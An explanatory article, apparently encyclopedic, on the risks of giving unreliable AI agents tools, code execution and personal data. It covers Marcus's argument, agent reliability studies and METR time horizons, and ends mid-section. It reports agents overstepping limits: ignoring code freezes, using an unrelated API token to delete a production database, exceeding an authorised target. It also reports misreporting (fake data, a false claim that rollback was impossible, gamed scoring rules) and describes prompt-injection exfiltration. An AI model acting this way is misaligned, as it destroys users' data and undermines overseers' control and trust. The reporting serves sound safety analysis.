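# Risks of connecting unreliable AI systems to tools, code execution and personal data

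## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

Some AI systems now read their users' email, run commands on their users' computers, fill in forms on websites and spend money. They also make mistakes, some of them very odd, and outsiders can sometimes trick them into acting against their users. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and a few other writers argued that this combination becomes dangerous long before machines become very intelligent. In their view, a system can do serious damage if it makes mistakes, many people use it, and it has access to code, the internet and people's data.

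### How an agent works

A *language model* is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to choose actions. But a model by itself only produces text. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that this text may contain useful instructions, which another process has to carry out.

The other process is ordinary software, and the functions it offers to the model are called *tools*. A tool might send an email or query a database. The model receives a description of each tool and its inputs. To use one, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the software runs the tool. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

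Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon and says the details are somewhere in the inbox. The software sends the model this request and the list of tools. The model first asks to search the mailbox for "Lisbon". The software runs the search, adds the messages it finds to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The conversation now includes the organiser's invitation, with a start date of "12/5", and the model requests a list of flights that arrive the day before. A travel site returns sixty. Their baggage fees differ, which makes the fares tedious to compare, so the model writes a short program to do it. The software then runs that program on a real computer, a step called *code execution*.

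On the fourth turn the model requests the user's saved preferences, an aisle seat and the company credit card, which an earlier session stored in a file. An agent's *memory* is the information it stores in one session and reads in later ones. On the fifth turn the model requests the purchase of a ticket, and the payment goes through. On the sixth it requests an email to the organiser with the arrival time. The seventh output is a sentence telling the user about the booking, with no tool request, so the software stops.

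A language model run in such a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again, is an *agent*. The word long had no settled meaning. The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions of it from people on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

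The Lisbon trip can go wrong without anyone noticing at first. If the organiser meant 12 May and the model reads "12/5" as 5 December, every later step looks sensible, and the assistant buys a cheap ticket for the wrong month. A chatbot that made the same error would have written a wrong date, which the user could have corrected before paying for anything. The software also adds whatever it fetches to the same conversation as the user's instructions, so a stranger who emails the user can get text into that conversation.

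### Spring 2023

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had this worry before chatbots had tools. Hendrix (2022), in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed him in April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Marcus complained that AI tools behaved erratically, that nobody had formal guarantees about them, "and yet we're giving them power". He meant the power to decide who gets a job or a loan and what medical advice a patient hears.

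On 23 March 2023, nine days after releasing GPT-4, then its strongest model, OpenAI announced plug-ins that let ChatGPT use other software. A plug-in was a machine-readable description of an online service. ChatGPT placed this description in the conversation so that the model could call the service when a user's request seemed to need it. Twelve companies, including the travel firms Expedia and KAYAK, built the first plug-ins. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter, and it published the code for another plug-in that could search a person's or a company's files, notes and emails.

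OpenAI restricted its own two plug-ins. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. The interpreter ran programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage, and the sandbox had no internet connection. OpenAI also warned of "mistaken or misaligned actions", and reported that its testers had found ways to make plug-ins without safeguards send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. By early June the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that the released product was vulnerable. He had ChatGPT open a web page that contained hidden instructions, and the user's private email leaked through the plug-ins. Willison called it the first working demonstration of its kind that he had seen.

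In late March, after the plug-ins launched, Marcus named the worry "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* distinguished it from the risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant superintelligent machines beyond human control. He thought the literature conflated the two risks. He did not expect superintelligent machines soon, and he thought language models had little to do with them. His near-term worry was the wide deployment of systems as unreliable as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He measured deployment by the number of people using a system and by the system's access to the world. His example of access was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

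On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video-game company called Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, GPT-4 broke it into smaller tasks, and the program carried out the commands that GPT-4 produced. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the guide that came with the program, lists internet access, file storage and long-term memory among its features. By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each command, but users could approve a batch of commands in advance or switch on a "continuous mode" that required no approval. The guide called this mode potentially dangerous and warned that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". It also recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, for tasks that needed high security. Human approval and isolation are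 still two of the main safeguards for agents, and AutoGPT's users could do without either from the first weeks.

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript in *Transcript* the same day. Marcus's opening statement ranged from disinformation, elections and bad medical advice to the motives of the technology companies and the need for independent scientists to examine AI systems before release. Two sentences dealt with agents. He told the senators that OpenAI's plug-ins had quickly led others to develop AutoGPT, and that its direct access to the internet, ability to write source code and greater automation might have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences". He compared the machines to bulls in a china shop.

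He got two details of the history slightly wrong. He said the plug-ins came a month after GPT-4, but OpenAI announced them after nine days. He also linked AutoGPT to the plug-ins, but it didn't depend on them, since it called GPT-4 directly through the user's own paid account. Neither error affects what he told the senators about access.

### The argument

Marcus never numbered his premises, but the essay and the testimony together give an argument of this form:

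1. AI systems make errors that are hard to predict.
2. Very many people use these systems.
3. Companies and users are giving the systems access to the world, which includes software, the internet, private data and other people.
4. The harm a system can do depends on its power and access more than on its intelligence.
5. So serious harm does not require superintelligence.

Marcus explained the first premise as well as giving examples. In the 2022 interview with Hendrix, he described a Tesla that, left to itself, would have run into a person holding a temporary stop sign. Its training had covered people and stop sign, but not the two together. If errors cluster in cases that the training missed, and nobody can list those cases beforehand, then a good record on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how a system will handle the next unfamiliar one. The premise is therefore about *reliability*, meaning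 how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system behaves, rather than how often it succeeds on average. The word "mediocre" is out of date, because by November 2026 ChatGPT ran on GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than the one Marcus wrote about. But a more capable model weakens his argument only to the extent that its failures have also become rarer, milder or easier to foresee.

At the Senate hearing, Altman said that users were fairly sophisticated and understood that they had to verify what the models told them, although he feared they would do so less as the models improved (Hendrix). This is some reason to worry less about chatbots' errors. It is a much weaker reason with an agent in AutoGPT's continuous mode, because a person may not be able to check anything before the result.

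The first two premises are also in tension, because people tend to abandon tools that do not work. AutoGPT got stuck in loops, invented facts and ran up bills, and Marcus conceded in 2026, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, that it "died a quick death" before it could cause much chaos. He was comparing it with OpenClaw, a newer and more popular agent with wider access to its users' machines. Both premises hold only for systems that work well enough for people to give them real work and stop checking it, but that still occasionally fail in unexpected and harmful ways. AutoGPT in 2023 did not work well enough for that. Improvement can therefore raise the risk for a while, if trust and access grow faster than reliability.

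The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Marcus defended it by saying that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world, and that ordinary people have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history without being geniuses. This is persuasive for harms that take one step, such as deleting a database, which needs one command and no insight. It is less persuasive for harms that need a long chain of competent actions, because an incompetent system is likely to fail along the way. Intelligence also helps a system, or the person behind it, gain access that nobody meant to grant. In the same essay, for example, Marcus cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could trick a human into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

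The conclusion is only that serious harm is possible without superintelligence, and it gives no probability. Marcus wrote that "we have no earthly idea" how likely his worst scenarios were. The word "serious" is also vague. Losing a mailbox is serious for the person who loses it, but the same essay also includes terrorists using language models in ways that lead to nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Evidence for the smaller harms does not establish the larger ones.

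### Mistakes and exploitation

The argument has two branches, which call for different evidence. In the first, the assistant causes harm that nobody intended, such as buying the December ticket or emptying the wrong folder while making room for the boarding pass. In the second, someone exploits the system. For example, an email instructs the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to a stranger, and the assistant does it. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection* and the theft of the data *exfiltration*. Willison later called the conditions that make it possible the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

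A lower error rate helps more with accidents than with attacks. If an assistant mishandles one email in ten thousand, most users will never see it happen. But an attacker can search for an email that the assistant mishandles and then send it to everybody.

Most of Marcus's essay is about exploitation, mainly by criminals who use their own language model to write phishing messages or propaganda. This misuse doesn't require the victim to have an agent. A piece by two of the people who disagreed with Marcus that week more clearly described the risk of outsiders turning a person's own assistant against them.

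The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus signed it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised it in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They argued that the letter exaggerated the models' abilities and that talk of machines replacing humanity drew resources away from existing problems. These included near-term security risks that did not require "a leap in the capabilities of the models". Attackers could hack personal assistants built on language models to reveal people's data or shut down systems, they wrote, and the assistants might even give rise to worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

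So the two sides disagreed about the pause but agreed on the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor were more specific than Marcus about where the risk would come from. They argued in AI Snake Oil that new capabilities and new dangers would both arise mainly from ChatGPT plug-ins and the thousands of applications into which developers were then building language models. They concluded that product safety and consumer protection law were a better framework than a halt to training, because a pause would not affect models already in use and because the harms differ so much between applications. Marcus thought near and distant risks both mattered, and he saw current systems as a "dress rehearsal" for later ones that might be harder to control.

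### What agents can reach in late 2026

The third premise, about access, was partly a forecast in 2023. The makers' own product pages now bear it out.

Coding agents have the deepest access to computers. Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a tool that reads a programmer's whole codebase, edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code* page, it can also operate Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run their online services, and can monitor a project's automatic tests and commit fixes without waiting for a person. It keeps notes between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* adds that the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever is less, load at the start of each new session, and that users can connect the agent to outside services and the Chrome browser.

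Browser agents act on websites much as a person would. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the user can log in to any website and then hand the browser back so that the agent can continue inside the account. The 2023 browser plug-in could not even submit a form.

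Office assistants can connect to people's email, calendars, files and workplace messages. ChatGPT agent can draw on Gmail, Google Calendar and the file store Box, and it can repeat a task every day, week or month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page advises "extra caution" with these connections because of the risk of unauthorised access to sensitive information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* for 2026 describe agents that work in the messaging service Slack and, if their creators allow it, answer follow-up messages that do not mention them. Since 28 August 2026, users have been able to link several Google accounts to ChatGPT at once, so a single conversation can draw on both a personal and a work inbox. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) notes that the permissions OpenAI requests for Gmail and Calendar go well beyond reading.

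Product pages understate the range of tools that AI systems use, because most tools never appear on them. Anthropic says the great majority of tool requests to Claude involve functions that its customers wrote for their own databases and internal systems.

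## How unreliable are AI agents in 2026?

When Marcus called the AI of 2023 "mediocre", he meant that it was unreliable and that it was nothing like the general intelligence other people feared. Agents have become far more capable since then. It is harder to tell how much more reliable they have become, because most tests measure only an agent's average success rate.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how predictable or how serious its failures are. Suppose an airline tries two assistants, and each handles 90% of refund requests correctly. One fails on every foreign-currency refund and no others, so the airline can pass those requests to its staff. The other fails on a tenth of requests at random, so the airline would have to check all of them. The average also counts a confirmation email that never goes out the same as a refund that goes to the wrong customer.

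Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure these differences. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had warned in 2023 about personal assistants built on language models. The group borrowed its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They divided it into four dimensions:

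- *Consistency*: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- *Robustness*: the agent copes when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: the agent's stated confidence tells the user when it is likely to fail.
- *Safety*: the agent rarely breaks the rules of its task, and does little damage when it does.

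The researchers looked only at ordinary variation and accidental faults, and left attacks out.

### How the scores work

If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its consistency score on a whole test is the average over the tasks. The variance of a yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this peak and subtracting the result from one gives the consistency formula.

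An agent that always solves a task scores 1, and so does an agent that never solves it, because its results are just as predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores only (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

The table gives the score for several success rates. It also gives the chances of succeeding in all five runs and in at least one of the five, assuming the runs are independent.

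| Success rate per run | Outcome consistency | All five runs succeed | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a programmer who can test five of its drafts and keep one that works will almost certainly get a working program. An airline that uses an agent with the same success rate to issue five refunds needs all five to be right, and has a 41% chance of at least one wrong refund.

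Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether the agent took similar actions on each run, in a similar order and at a similar cost. They measured robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. If rewording the requests cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75.

Predictability has two parts. An agent has good *calibration* if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% confident. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident about the tasks it solves than about the tasks it fails. An agent can have either without the other. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

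To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a rule violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the product from one. A minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Four minor violations in a hundred tasks therefore give the same score, 0.99, as one severe violation in a hundred. The researchers left safety out of their overall score because an average can similarly hide a rare disaster.

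### Two years of small gains

The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked as an agent on two established tests. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer, consults a database, changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

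The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the names and formats the tools used, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and on both it lagged behind accuracy. Consistency was the weakest point. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice in models that allowed it, so the differences came from things like arithmetic rounding and server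 load. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

Most agents handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when a request was simply reworded. The latest models were somewhat better at handling rewording. With some models, a customer who asked to "end my plan" might not get the same service as one who asked to cancel a subscription.

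Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. Users can therefore put more trust in an agent's estimate of how often it succeeds. Discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures by confidence, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. On open-ended work, an agent's confidence still does not reliably show which tasks it failed.

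The clearest progress was in following rules. Recent models committed far fewer violations, and the most capable model from each company did best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Later models may have improved further. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after a particular incident, and a company can more easily fix a failure it has seen than one nobody has thought of.

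The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Two tests are a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do. The researchers used only one *scaffold* (the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools) for each test, and another might have given different results. A language model judged whether the agents broke rules. Rare disasters are also hard to catch with so few tasks. Each model had 130 conversations (five runs of 26 tasks), so an agent that did something terrible in 1% of conversations would have a 27% chance of finishing all of them without doing so.

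The scores also depend more on accuracy than the researchers suggest. An agent that solves 95% of a test on average cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.81, no matter how its failures are spread across the tasks. High enough accuracy would therefore make agents consistent too, but the agents tested had not reached that point on these two tests by mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late to be included in the study.

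### Errors over many steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and it can go wrong at any of them. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. By this calculation, an agent that makes ordinary mistakes has little chance of completing a very long task.

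But the calculation assumes that every error ruins the task, and agents often notice and fix their errors. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent's instructions are faulty. It examined 575 "skills", packages of instructions and programs that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and found contradictions in about two thirds of them. One package for drawing charts specified two versions of the same software library.

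The researchers then built 49 tasks around such faults and gave them to three models. The agents read the faulty instructions in nearly every run, so the models differed mainly in how they responded. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the faulty instructions and failed in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered in 56% of the runs in which it encountered the fault.

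If the agent in the 50-step task repaired 56% of its errors, only 0.44% of its steps would leave an unrepaired error, and it would complete 80% of the tasks instead of 61%. This is only an illustration, because the 56% recovery rate comes from a different setting.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never errs on half of its 50-step tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it now completes 68% of the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, has an example of such clustering from tests of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with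 a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed five times in a row on only 3% of them, whereas GPT-5 could do so on at least a third.

Clustering helps users who can find out beforehand which tasks an agent always solves. If a task is among the third that the agent always fails, trying again will not help.

Some errors also produce further errors. In the Lisbon example, the assistant misread the date once and did everything else correctly, and nothing prompted it to fix the mistake. Agents can repair an error only if they notice it and can still undo it. A broken program usually produces an error message, but a refund to the wrong customer produces an ordinary receipt. The pessimistic calculation is therefore more accurate for payments, deletions and sent messages than for programming.

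### How long a task can an agent finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, which measures the combined effect of an agent's errors and repairs. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks and times them. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

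These horizons have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

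A 50% chance of success is of little use to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates that the best public models of February and March 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). Across recent models, the 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

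The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that such numbers might arise because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete half of the 12-hour tasks and a quarter of the 24-hour ones. On this model, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, because 0.5 raised to the power 0.32 is 0.8. For this agent, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

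METR's estimate of an hour and a half is well short of that, although the ranges are wide. Agents seem to fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. The likely reason is that failures cluster on certain tasks, as they did in GPT-5's results, and agents fail these tasks however short they are.

The choice between these models matters most at high levels of reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model predicts that the agent can complete tasks of about ten minutes 99% of the time. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through METR's 50% and 80% estimates for that agent, predicts about 44 seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So nobody has a good measurement of how long a task agents can complete at the level of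 reliability a careful person would want before letting one make payments alone.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace, so METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same. Agents would then become steadily more dependable on tasks of a fixed length. On the same type of curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about 16% of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon fails about 8%. Rabanser's group found much slower progress, but they tried to measure reliability separately from success, while METR measures only success. Users may not notice fewer failures anyway, because they tend to give better agents longer tasks.

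*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

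Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tests at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes to be illegitimate, because the agent had met the scoring rule without properly doing the task. A user who relies on an automatic check would accept such work.

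### Agents in real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained and mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test. Its human completion times also come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

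OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that, in the company's own research, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. Results varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed in 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A 46% success rate at two to four hours puts the 50% horizon for this work slightly below that length. METR's tests suggest a horizon of a working week, which is more than ten times longer.

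Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger at 80% success. He converted leading models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026. He estimated that this was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for real work at Google, so those horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

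His comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7 hours is a projection, and at the current pace METR's 80% estimate from the spring would have grown to only a little over four hours by September. Critics pointed out that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. This objection is serious at high success rates, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent would reach 80% at any length. Even so, four hours is about twenty times twelve minutes, and much of that difference probably comes from the messiness of real work.

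*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of ability. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

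### Is "mediocre" still the right word?

The claim that AI systems are narrow is badly out of date as a description of their ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in the subject. It also leads on software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and it can fill in a tax form or organise a calendar (OpenAI). In an earlier report, from September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A single system with this range is general-purpose in any ordinary sense, although its skill is uneven and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

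Agents can produce these mathematical results and still be unreliable, because mathematicians need only one correct proof and can check it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and the 495 or so failures waste only computing time. The airline can't have its agent issue a refund 500 times and keep only the best result. Training widens the gap between these two kinds of task, because companies can most easily reward a model for success where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

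The claim about reliability remains partly true. On a task of a given length, agents fail much less often than they did in 2023. They also break fewer of the rules they are given and estimate their overall success rate more accurately. But they still succeed on one run and fail on the next, and on open-ended work their confidence is a poor guide to which results are wrong. Marcus's argument depended more on this unpredictability than on how frequent errors were.

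As agents improve, people have more reason to stop checking their work. Rabanser and colleagues note that the same error rate can be tolerable with a human check and unacceptable without one. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still save time if a person reviews each result, but without that review, its errors go straight into an airline's accounts or a company's database.

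## What goes wrong when an agent runs code and nobody is attacking it?

Most of the well-known accidents with coding agents are deletions. An agent is working on something routine, it runs one command, and a live database or a folder of files disappears. Several things usually have to go wrong before the loss is permanent:

1. The agent mistakes where it is working or what a command will affect. For instance, it takes a live database for a test copy.
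2. It has, or finds, more access than its task needs.
3. It runs a command that nobody can undo.
4. No person or program stops the command.
5. The backups are missing or out of date, or the same command deletes them.

Getting any one of these right would prevent or reduce the loss. As an invented example, suppose an agent mistakes a live system for a test copy in one task out of a thousand, and each of the other four things goes wrong a fifth of the time. If they are independent, the user permanently loses data in one task out of 625,000. But one careless decision can remove several protections at once, and somebody who gives an agent full access to a live database is also less likely to have set up separate backups. If the four always go wrong together, the user loses data in one task out of 5,000.

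### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using an agent from Replit, whose website lets people create and run software, to build a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post about the case, says he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days of working with it, and came back to find the database gone. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, says he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

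In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). This explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the system. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and the answer can be wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. A user who believed this might have given up on the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin was able to recover it.

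Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. NDTV reported that Lemkin also complained that the agent had hidden bugs behind fake data and fake reports, but this is his own account.

Masad wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers change and test a program, had deleted data from production, the version people use. Separate databases for development and production would have stopped the accident early. The code freeze could not stop it because it was only an instruction in the conversation, which no software enforced. Replit began separating the databases automatically that weekend. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan changes without touching live code.

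### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an accident at the company in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

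To do this the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the live database was gone nine seconds later. Railway's system had not prompted for confirmation.

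The credential that the agent found was almost certainly a Railway token. Crane and Railway both describe it as one, and both reproduce the request that the agent sent to Railway. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes instead that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway replied, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that it offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, and that this one had access to the whole account. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.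 Either way, the token violated the security principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its task needs.

Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when customers deleted them through its website, but this request went through its programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He spent that Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data, so the permanent loss to PocketOS and its customers was mainly time. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane confirmed the recovery.

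All five things on the list went wrong here, so there were five chances to prevent the accident or limit its damage. The agent could have looked up which systems used the volume. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been narrower, and a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself would have brought in a person. A backup stored elsewhere would have shortened the crisis. Railway chose to extend the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which protects a customer even if an agent makes all the same mistakes again.

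PocketOS did have a written safeguard. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent afterwards listed the rules it had broken. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He also pointed to a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

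### Commands that reached live data

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who was reworking a personal website with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

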